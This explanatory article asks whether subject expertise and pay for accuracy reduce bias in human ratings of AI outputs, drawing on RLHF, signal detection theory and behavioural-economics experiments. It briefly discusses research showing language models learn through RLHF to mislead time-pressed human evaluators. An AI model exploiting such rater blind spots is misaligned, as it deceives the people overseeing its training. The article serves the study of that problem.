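# Do expertise and incentives remove bias from human evaluation of AI outputs?

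## What is bias in a judgement of an AI output, and how is it measured?

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge what an AI system produces, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two answers is better, or whether a piece of advice could do harm. Most of this evaluation concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers use the judgements to measure and train their models, so a mistake that evaluators tend to share can end up in a model's behaviour. One common response is to hire experts, people with training or long practice in the subject of the output. Another is to make evaluators' pay depend on whether their judgements are right. Economists and psychologists were studying how skill and money affect biased judgement long before people evaluated chatbots.

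### The work and the people who do it

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to one question and picks the better one, sometimes under strict instructions. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes the guidelines that 16 annotators followed when comparing long research reports. They had to write down what the question called for, read each report in full without comparing it to the other, reread both side by side to compare them on four dimensions of quality, and only then choose, giving one to three sentences of reasons. The fixed order guards against settling on a favourite after a few paragraphs. Experts in *ResearchQA* (2025) had four options (left, right, tie, both bad) and saw the two answers in random order.

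A rubric breaks quality into criteria and assigns points to each. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers both scored answers with rubrics and compared answers with each other on the same 30 legal tasks, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which award points for structure, style and substance and subtract them for irrelevant material or invented facts. A rubric records why an answer received its score, but it can miss anything its author didn't foresee, and a rater's overall impression tends to influence the scores for individual criteria. Comparisons take in qualities that an experienced lawyer recognises but would struggle to list, though they are hard to audit afterwards.

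In a correctness check, an evaluator decides whether a single answer is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. Most of the readers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The researchers also recruited ten computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

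A red-teamer looks for inputs that make the system do something harmful or unintended, rather than judging a fixed set of items. The resulting list of failures doesn't show how many others the red-teamer never thought to look for.

Pay for this work varies widely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training, and more than half of those with a time target said it was often too short for accurate work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170. It also reported that experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs'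 *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for red-teaming jobs open to US residents. Its medians for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

Advertised rates are a poor guide to earnings because they give little indication of how many hours of work are available. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or a little over $130 each per day. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid tier attracts professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

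Nearly all of these figures are hourly rates, so evaluators earn the same for an hour's work whether their verdicts are right or wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, readers got $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

### Where the verdicts go

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the usual pipeline. Raters choose between pairs of answers. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible under this formula:

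P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the same pairs without a reward model. Rubric scores can also serve as the reward.

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities: correctness, the ratings that people give under time pressure, and the automatic score that a reward model produces to imitate those ratings. The language model is trained on the automatic score. If raters reliably overlook a flaw, the reward model learns not to penalize it, and nothing in training then steers the language model away from it.

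Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models, use both comparisons and rubrics. Bias in these judgements distorts the ranking but does not change the models themselves. Release decisions are less mechanical. Managers consider red-team findings and test results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, but they cannot take into account a dangerous ability that every evaluator missed.

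### Bias and noise

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate bias and noise with teams of five friends at a shooting arcade. One team is biased because its shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, so another shot from that team would probably land in the same area. Noise is the scatter of shots that should land in the same place. When people evaluate AI outputs, a group of raters is biased if they all score fluent answers too generously, and two raters are noisy if they give the same answer a 4 and an 8.

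The two combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter. Suppose raters share a bias of +1 point and scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2. One rater then has a mean squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging the scores of n raters who work independently divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. The error falls to 1 + 4/16 = 1.25 with 16 raters and 1.04 with 100, but it can't fall below 1, the square of the bias, however many raters are added.

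A single expert with the same bias as the crowd and half the scatter would have an error of 1 + 1 = 2. This is much lower than the crowd's error of 5, but the improvement comes entirely from reduced noise. A developer who noticed only that the expert was more consistent and closer to the truth could easily conclude that expertise had removed the bias.

Noise is also easier to detect than bias, because nobody needs to know the right answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the method to Evan Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. People who do the same job are given the same realistic case, and the spread of their judgements shows the noise. Executives at one insurer expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was about 55%.

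Developers often check raters in the same way, by measuring inter-rater agreement. High agreement rules out much of the noise, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all the raters share. Yang and colleagues warn that raters may converge on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

The difference between random error and bias matters a great deal for RLHF. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as one who flips a coin on some share of the pairs. Suppose careful raters would prefer an answer 80% of the time, and one label in five is a coin flip. The answer still wins 74% of the labels, and the reward model still ranks it higher. Now suppose raters choose the more confident-sounding of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The formula above then gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the more confident-sounding answer. Collecting ten times as many labels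 would make the estimate of that gap more precise but would not remove it.

### Sensitivity and threshold

When the verdict is a plain accept or reject, psychologists use signal detection theory, which *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains in detail. The theory assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the evaluator, who rejects any output that arouses more than a certain amount. Bad outputs arouse more suspicion than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Performance depends on how far apart the two groups are (sensitivity) and on how much suspicion the evaluator needs to reject an output (the threshold).

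Let H be the share of bad outputs that the evaluator catches, and F the share of good outputs that the evaluator wrongly rejects. The false approval rate, the share of bad outputs that get through, is 1 − H. (Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate, since for them approval is the positive verdict.) The function z turns a share into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Then:

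d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. A c of 0 is a neutral threshold, a negative c means the evaluator rejects readily, and a positive c means the evaluator rejects only when strongly suspicious. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas for a language model's decisions about whether to act.

Take two evaluators, one of whom catches more errors:

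| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs caught (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected (F) | 20% | 35% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | −0.45 |
| Correct verdicts if 10% of outputs are bad | 80% | 67.5% |
| Correct verdicts if 90% of outputs are bad | 80% | 87.5% |

B's false approval rate is half of A's, but B is no better at telling good outputs from bad. A could match B by becoming more suspicious. The percentage of correct verdicts is also misleading, because which evaluator scores higher depends on the share of bad outputs, as the last two rows show.

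Confusing an evaluator's threshold for reporting an error with their ability to detect errors leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually their threshold has changed, and that finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from good ones. Radiologists were once disturbed that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. After learning that different thresholds were partly responsible, they began reading every image with a low threshold and rereading the suspicious ones with a high one. Incentives can change the threshold alone. A bonus for every error caught, with no penalty for false alarms, rewards an evaluator for rejecting more outputs, even if the evaluator gets no better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

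A threshold is biased, in the sense used here, when it differs from the one justified by how harmful each of the two errors is. A threshold away from zero can therefore be right. For example, someone screening answers should reject on slight suspicion when looking for instructions that could kill people, but not when looking for clumsy prose.

d′ and c separate cleanly only if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and accept-or-reject verdicts cannot confirm that. Testing it requires graded ratings, such as how confident the evaluator is in each verdict. The near-tie between A and B is exact only under this assumption, so for real evaluators it is approximate.

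A rater comparing two answers doesn't need a threshold, because they only have to say which one seems better. If one answer is good and the other bad, a rater with A's sensitivity should pick the good one about 88% of the time, provided they don't already favour one position on the screen.

### When the right answer is needed

Researchers can detect this kind of bias without knowing which answer is better. They can show raters every pair of answers twice, with the sides swapped. If raters choose the left-hand answer 58% of the time, quality cannot explain the excess over 50%, since each answer appeared on the left exactly once. Researchers can also test the effect of a label by keeping the text the same, changing the name of its supposed author, and checking whether the judgements change. Both tests work because only an irrelevant feature changes. Order and authorship are clearly irrelevant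 to how good a text is, but length is harder to classify because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

Randomising the order of the outputs, as *ResearchQA* did, stops a preference for the output on the left from favouring one model over another, but the preference still affects each verdict.

A swap test proves that some verdicts are wrong but doesn't identify which ones. To identify them, or to calculate H, F or d′, the investigator needs ground truth, which is the correct verdict established independently of the evaluator being tested. Wen and colleagues chose tasks that had it. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had settled the reading questions, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 automatic tests. Developers get a little ground truth by slipping gold questions, which have known answers, into ordinary work.

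In law, judgements are much harder to check against a correct answer. Winning in court is a poor measure of a brief's quality, as Yang and colleagues point out, because a strong brief can fail on bad facts. They instead had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, write each piece of work at three intended levels of quality under different prompts, and used the intended order as the correct answer. A lawyer with over 30 years' practice had judged this approach realistic. Single comparisons matched the intended order about 67% of the time, and rubric scores about 54%. This is good evidence that the two methods differ, but weaker evidence about their accuracy, because the prompts may have changed only something that lawyers notice when they see two drafts together, rather than quality.

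Some questions have no correct verdict. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators may legitimately prefer different answers, and the guidelines for comparing research reports were meant to align how annotators understood the criteria without enforcing one "correct" aesthetic preference. Kahneman likewise exempts film reviewers from his call to reduce noise. A useful test for telling a legitimate preference from a bias is whether it follows the content. Someone who likes short answers will pick the short one on either side of the screen and readily give that reason, while someone who picks whatever is on the left would be embarrassed to learn they were doing so.

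Taste can still bias a group's average rating. If a model is meant to suit the general public and only lawyers rate it, their average rating is a skewed estimate of what the public wants, even though no lawyer has made a mistake.

### Three things that "professional" can mean

Subject knowledge, practice at evaluating, and pay are separate things, though discussions of professional evaluators tend to conflate them. An attorney paid $400 an hour may never have judged an AI answer, while a data worker paid $15 may have judged thousands, many in subjects where she had no training. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did warm-up exercises and had a financial stake in each verdict, but they had no special knowledge of the passages.

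Subject knowledge comes in degrees. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes evaluators who receive questions at random from "near-experts" and "deep experts", and its near-expert condition excludes questions outside each annotator's field. A recruiter may class a tax lawyer as an expert, but the lawyer may not know enough maritime law to grade an answer on it.

Practice at evaluating AI outputs also involves more than familiarity with the technology. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people tried to tell AI responses from human ones, and neither their sensitivity nor their threshold varied systematically with how much they used chatbots. Identifying AI responses is a different task from finding mistakes in them, so this is only weak evidence against the assumption that heavy users must be better judges.

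A high hourly rate affects who applies for the job, while payment for accuracy gives the people already doing it more to gain from a correct verdict. A study that compares well-paid specialists with low-paid crowd workers varies knowledge, practice and pay at once, so if the specialists do better, we can't tell which of the three caused the difference.

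## Does paying for accuracy reduce known biases?

Experimenters can isolate the effect of paying for accuracy by giving similar people the same task and changing only the pay. Economists and psychologists have run many such experiments, partly because they disagree about what to expect. When an experiment shows people reasoning badly, economists often object that the participants had too little at stake to think hard. Psychologists reply that most volunteers are already trying, and that trying harder doesn't help someone who doesn't know the principle needed to solve the problem.

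Because of this disagreement, psychologists often pose hypothetical questions or pay a flat fee, while economists pay by performance and expect their colleagues to do the same. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, searched the American Economic Review from 1970 to 1997 and found no experiment that paid participants regardless of how they performed. The experimental economist Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, called his field's attachment to paying participants almost religious. He argued that small payments can weaken people's own interest in a task and that very large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, defended real stakes because paid and unpaid participants may give the same answers on average and still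 react differently to whatever the experimenter is testing.

### When effort helps

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that compared participants who earned nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. Most often, pay did not change average performance. Moving from no pay to modest pay made a difference more often than moving from modest pay to high pay.

To explain the mixed results, Camerer and Hogarth borrowed three ideas from the economics of production. Labour is the mental effort a person puts in. Cognitive capital is the methods, skills and rules of thumb the person already has. Production is what the task demands. Pay increases labour, but extra labour improves the result only if the person has a method that suits the task and the task rewards trying harder. Cognitive capital takes days or years to build, so it hardly changes during an experiment of one to three hours.

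In a study of auditing by Libby and Lipe, paying for performance helped participants recall items but made little difference when they only had to recognise them. Participants studied 28 checks that a firm might use to control its accounts, such as keeping spoiled cheques on file. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, plus $5 if they finished among the top five. Those paid for performance worked about three minutes longer and recalled an average of 12.0 items, against 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When participants had to recognise the items on a new list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8. People can recall more items by searching their memory for longer, but when they see an item on a list, they either recognise it or don't.

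In an experiment by Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska, higher pay increased effort but not accuracy. People heard four digits and repeated them back, adding 0 or 1 to each. Their pupils widened more when the reward was higher, a physical sign of harder work. They already got 88% right for low pay, which left little room to improve. Pay can also make no difference when a task is very hard, as in Samuelson and Bazerman's problem of working out the best bid for a company. Bidding real money did not improve people's bids.

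Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found that pay made people's predictions slightly less accurate. Participants saw 20 students' grades and predicted which students had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents per correct prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right. The loss was small, and Camerer and Hogarth caution that many of the studies in which pay did harm have methodological problems. Still, a rater offered a bonus might plausibly try to outdo a good rubric in the same way.

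On this account, a bonus should help an evaluator check that each of forty citations exists, because that takes only patience. It should do little to help her find a flaw in a proof that uses mathematics she never learned.

In many of the studies where pay did not change the average answer, it made the answers less scattered, probably because fewer people answered thoughtlessly. In one experiment on how much people would pay for something, higher stakes halved the standard deviation without changing the average. Raters who agree more after a bonus may therefore be as biased as before. Pay does not always reduce scatter, though. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people to divide money with someone else, and answers were less scattered when the money was hypothetical, clustering around an even split. This result has little bearing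 on accuracy, because there is no correct way to divide the money.

The review has two weaknesses. Camerer and Hogarth included mostly studies they happened to know, and they invite readers to treat the paper as an informed essay. They also counted results instead of pooling them, which can hide a modest effect when many of the studies are too small to detect it on their own. Few of the studies offered sums large enough to matter much to the participants.

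### A month's income for a correct answer

For *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues ran a 2019 experiment with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further than in the United States. A correct answer could earn a student either a standard laboratory bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

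Every student first answered two questions for no bonus. The researchers then told students for the first time that they could earn one, and each student answered two questions about a different bias, with one of the two chosen at random for payment. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to the standard or the large bonus, so the comparison between those two bonuses is sound. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because the unpaid questions always came first.

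The researchers chose four biases for which the problems have objectively correct answers:

- Base-rate neglect is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case.
- Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate.
- The third bias appears in the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule and often pick cards that cannot reveal a violation.
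- The fourth is reliance on a quick, wrong intuition, which the Cognitive Reflection Test measures.

Base-rate neglect and the card task each came in an abstract and a more familiar version, which makes six tasks.

In the best-known base-rate problem, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of those without it. A woman has a positive result. How likely is she to have cancer? Many people give an answer near 80%, but it is far too high. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

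P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Likewise, if 1% of AI outputs are bad, an evaluator who catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 9.6% of the good ones will be mistaken in about 92% of her rejections.

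The large bonus made students spend 39% longer on each question than students with the standard bonus, who took about as long as they had with no bonus. The table shows the effect of the extra time on the five tasks that have a right-or-wrong score. Its last column gives the largest gain consistent with the data, which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Extra time with large bonus | Correct with standard bonus | Change with large bonus | Largest gain not ruled out |
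|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, given as probabilities | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Card task, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Card task, drinking-age rule | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Only the improvement in cognitive reflection was statistically significant. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%.

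To test anchoring, the researchers used each student's phone number and year of birth to generate a number near 20 or near 80, called the anchor. They then asked for estimates such as how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. With the standard bonus, estimates rose by 0.49 for each extra point in the anchor, so students with the high number guessed roughly 30 higher than students with the low one. With the large bonus, estimates rose by 0.51 per point, though the data do not rule out that the large bonus reduced this effect by up to 0.17.

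The extra time the students took suggests that they believed the offer, and about two-thirds of them later recalled the exact amount of the bonus. They also don't seem to have been less able than most people, since without a bonus they answered 34% of the reflection questions correctly, close to the 36% in an international dataset of almost 45,000 people.

Enke and colleagues also asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who had studied experimental economics to predict the results. These forecasters knew how the participants had done without a bonus, and on average they expected performance to rise by about 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the large one. They were right that the errors wouldn't disappear, but more than half of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval, and 90% of those misses were too optimistic. If specialists in these experiments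 overestimate the effect of bonuses, a developer designing a bonus scheme for raters probably will too.

Among students in the same pay condition, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. This is a correlation, and stronger students may work faster, but it fits the view that most students didn't know how to approach the problem, rather than lacking time to solve it. That would help explain why paying them had so little effect.

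### The case for small but real gains

In *Behavioral economics enhancers*, psychologist Eldad Yechiam (2024) argues that researchers have given up on incentives too easily. He bases this on meta-analyses, which pool many studies to estimate one effect. They usually report it as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. At a d of 0.2, the average paid participant does better than about 58% of unpaid participants, compared with 50% if pay had no effect. A study with 100 participants would detect an effect that small only 17% of the time, so most studies of that size would find no significant effect even if pay helped a little.

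The evidence on cognitive reflection supports his view. An earlier analysis of more than a hundred studies had found no effect of incentives, but Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, pooled only experiments that directly compared paid and unpaid groups, with 2,836 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.21. When they reanalyzed the earlier dataset using only the studies with monetary incentives, the effect became significant there too.

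The same two researchers examined the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the classic problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and often rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Across 11 studies, Yechiam reports that pay multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.40 (d = 0.19), which would raise a 45% chance of answering correctly to about 53%. Most of the individual studies found no significant effect, and larger payments did not work detectably better than small ones.

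Yechiam also cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which people priced products after seeing an arbitrary amount of money. The correlation between the amount and the price was 0.31 without incentives and 0.16 when participants faced the full consequences of their choices. This looks more encouraging than the Nairobi result, but the two correlations come from different studies, which may have differed in more than pay.

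Selective publication can also create small effects more easily than large ones. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals and corrected for this selection. An imprecise study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large, so if researchers and journals prefer significant results, the least precise published estimates will be the most inflated. Their basic method plots the estimates against their standard errors, fits a line, and takes the line's value at a standard error of zero as the corrected estimate. Several other methods with weaker assumptions gave nearly the same result.

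After the correction, the effect of pay was close to zero in field experiments. In laboratory experiments, it was a partial correlation of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14), which corresponds to a d of about 0.14 in a simple comparison of two equal groups. Cala and colleagues note that the meta-analyses of pay and performance in psychology, some of which report much larger effects, made no such correction. Cala and colleagues' data cover school grades, blood donation and ordinary work as well as reasoning, so they are weak evidence about any particular bias. But they make it unlikely that researchers have overlooked a large effect of pay on judgement.

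### Haste and missing methods

The two sides report similar effects. When Enke and colleagues raised the bonus a hundredfold, scores on the reflection test improved by about 0.20 standard deviations, almost exactly the effect that Yechiam and Zeif found for paying people versus not paying them. Yechiam stresses that the effect exists, while Enke and colleagues stress that most of the errors remain. Both are right, but the second point matters more for a developer, because a bias that shrinks slightly will still reach the reward model.

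The gains are also uneven because some mistakes are easier to catch than others. One question on the reflection test says that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and that the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120, so the ball must cost 5. A simple sum exposes the mistake, and payment can prompt people to check. In the mammography problem, an answer of 80% doesn't lead to any obvious contradiction. Someone who has never learned to weigh the healthy women with positive results against the sick ones may study the figures for five more minutes and feel just as sure.

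Changing the problem improved accuracy more than changing the pay did, and it cost far less than $130 per person. Across all pay levels, students in Nairobi solved 14% of the abstract card problems and 57% of the logically identical ones about under-age drinking. Presenting base rates as numbers of people, with a diagram, raised correct answers from 11% to 26%.

Yechiam accepts that incentives work mainly on errors that come from quick associations. He lists several tendencies that pay doesn't change, including overweighting small probabilities and asking more for an object one owns than one would pay to buy it. Higher stakes can also strengthen a known pattern. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, returned to Nairobi to test the Allais paradox. People choose between a certain prize and a gamble that offers a 10% chance of five times as much, an 89% chance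 of the same prize and a 1% chance of nothing. In a second choice, both options lose the same 89% chance of the prize. Under standard theory, this shouldn't affect anyone's preference, yet many people take the safer option only in the first case. The gap between the two choices grew from 9.8 to 24.1 percentage points when the researchers multiplied the prizes by 100. These are preferences with no correct answer, so they aren't biases in the sense used here, but they are evidence against any general rule that people become more rational as the stakes rise.

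Laboratory results may understate what pay can do over a longer period. Camerer and Hogarth point out that a worker who expects to earn more for accuracy next year can take a course, ask for advice or practise, and so learn the method that participants in a one-hour session lack. Economists have studied loan officers under different pay schemes partly for this reason. In the laboratory, one session of experience improved performance about as much as tripling the pay or more. Such learning needs feedback, however, and a bonus needs an agreed right answer and a payment formula people understand. Enke and colleagues used a simple all-or-nothing bonus because earlier work suggested that participants understand simple payment rules better.

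### Paying people who have wrong AI advice

Few of these experiments involved AI, but a recent series tested payment for accuracy on people who could consult a chatbot. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that the chatbot almost always got wrong. Participants could decline any question. In three of the five experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

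Without AI or payment for accuracy, people got 27% or 28% of the questions right. Access to the AI cut that to between 7% and 11%, so some people must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Payment raised accuracy to between 14% and 17%, recovering roughly a third of the loss. In the two experiments where participants could choose whether to see the advice, those paid for accuracy asked for it less often, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3.

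This improvement is larger than most of those in Nairobi, and it fits the same explanation, since people can ignore a suggestion or say "I don't know" without learning a new method. But even with money at stake, participants with AI advice declined at most 8% of the questions, while unpaid participants without advice declined between 17% and 35%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, paid participants answered 14% of the questions correctly, declined 7% and got the other 79% wrong. They lost an average of about 6.5 cents a question, and would have lost nothing if they had declined every question.

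Ten cents is a small sum, and the researchers don't know whether a larger one would have made people more careful. But a penalty for wrong answers gives people a reason to decline a question only if they suspect they might be wrong. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with access to AI rated theirs at about 76 out of 100 without payment and 74 with it, and the difference was not significant.

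## Do experienced professionals lose the biases that novices show?

Years in a job might teach people a method they lack, which paying them for accuracy can't do. Economists have tested this by giving professionals the same tasks as students and other novices. The best evidence that experience removes a bias comes from people who trade sports memorabilia.

### Swapping cards and mugs

The endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more because they own it. In the classic demonstration, the economist Jack Knetsch gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap it for the other, but 89% of the mug owners and 90% of the chocolate owners kept what they had. Taste alone can't explain both figures. If a share p of people prefer the mug, then 1 − p of the mug owners and p of the chocolate owners should swap, so the two rates should average one half whatever p is.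 The test can detect the bias without anyone knowing which object is better, much like showing raters the same two answers with the sides reversed.

For *Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List went to a sports-card show to test for the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. He gave people one of two pieces of memorabilia and offered to exchange it for the other. Without the effect, about half would be expected to swap. About 45% of dealers did, but only about 23% of other visitors. He found no significant effect among people who made at least six trades a month. A year later he repeated the test with mugs and chocolate bars, and people who traded memorabilia at least 11 times a month again showed no sign of the effect.

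These comparisons don't prove that trading changed anyone. People who hate parting with their possessions may trade rarely or give up dealing, so the remaining dealers would look unbiased even if none of them had learned anything. If experience teaches people to avoid an error, an AI developer could benefit from training its raters, but if a profession only filters out people who make the error, the developer would have to find raters who don't already make it.

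To separate learning from selection, List (2011) gave trading experience to only some participants in a follow-up with the same main title, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* He recruited 60 visitors who normally made no trades and assigned them to two groups by their hour of arrival. One group received about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made over the next six months. The other group received neither. List tested both groups three times, with new objects each time.

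| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10% (3 of 30) | 34% (10 of 29) | 55% (16 of 29) |
| Not encouraged | 13% (4 of 30) | 11% (3 of 28) | 21% (6 of 29) |

Since the groups started out alike, selection can't explain the gap in February. List notes that the groups were small and that people who had earned lottery tickets for trading may have felt they ought to trade in the test too. The second weakness is hard to dismiss, because a swap rate near 50% is only indirect evidence of good choices. People who swapped to please the experimenter, or who tossed a coin, would also move the rate towards 50%.

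### What the traders had learned

List suggested that experienced traders are surer of what things are worth to them. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, doubted that this explained the results with mugs and chocolate, since years of dealing in baseball cards shouldn't help anyone decide whether they would like a mug. They distinguished uncertainty about the objects from uncertainty about trading itself, such as worry about being cheated or offending the person who gave you the object. People who feel uneasy about trading make only the trades with an obvious gain, so they never find out that the doubtful ones are usually harmless.

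The experiment varied people's experience of trading while keeping their experience of the objects the same. The 74 participants, in Martinique, were mostly economics students. In each of three practice rounds, everyone received one of two everyday items, such as a packet of coffee or a packet of rice. Some participants could choose whether to trade with each other. Others had to trade, because they lost their item if they still had the same kind at the end of the round. After the practice rounds, each participant received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of paper and decided, alone with the experimenter, whether to exchange it.

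An average of 31.9% swapped after free trading and 46.3% after forced trading. In the free-trading group, three out of ten participants who had made two or three voluntary trades swapped in the final test, the same proportion as among those who had made none. The samples are small, and the difference between free and forced trading falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.054). Participants may also have taken forced trading as a sign that the experimenters approved of swapping. Engelmann and Hollard reply that a wish to please the experimenter is itself a concern about the process of trading, unrelated to which object a person prefers.

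If they are right, the dealers had spent years learning a skill that was narrower than sound judgement of value and could be learned in three well-chosen rounds. That would also explain why the skill carried over from cards to mugs, since both involved the same act of swapping.

*Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003) tested one explanation of why errors fade in some markets. People who trade repeatedly may move their valuations towards the prices they see without getting any better at acting on their own preferences. Raters who see one another's scores could converge in the same way without becoming more accurate.

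### Traders who take risks for a living

Swapping one object for another involves little risk. Professional traders make risky decisions every day, so one might expect them to have lost the biases that affect such decisions.

Results on the Allais paradox partly support this. *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders* (Haigh and List, 2005) compared students with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures and options exchange. Some people in both groups changed their preference when both options lost the same chance of a prize, but the traders did so less often.

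The same two researchers got the opposite result for myopic loss aversion. People with this bias feel losses more strongly than equal gains and judge investments over short periods. The more often they check a good investment, the more losses they see and the less they want to hold it. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) gave 54 people from the Chicago exchange and 64 students 100 units in each of nine rounds and asked how much they wanted to bet. A bet had a one-third chance of gaining 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Some participants bet one round at a time and saw each result, while others placed the same bet on three rounds at once and saw only the combined result.

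Suppose that a person feels a loss δ times as strongly as an equal gain. A single one-unit bet is worth taking if:

(1/3) × 2.5 − (2/3) × δ > 0, so δ < 1.25

Over three rounds, even one win leaves the person ahead overall, and all three bets lose only 8 times in 27. Adding up the possible totals gives:

(1 × 7.5 + 6 × 4 + 12 × 0.5 − 8 × 3δ) / 27 > 0, so δ < 1.56

Someone with a δ of 1.4 would therefore refuse the bets one by one and accept them in threes, although the odds are identical.

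Students bet an average of 51 units when they saw every result and 62.5 when they saw combined results. Traders bet 45 and almost 75, so the difference was more than twice as large. Haigh and List had expected it to be smaller for traders. They quadrupled the traders' stakes to make the money worth their attention, and the pattern persisted when both groups bet their own winnings.

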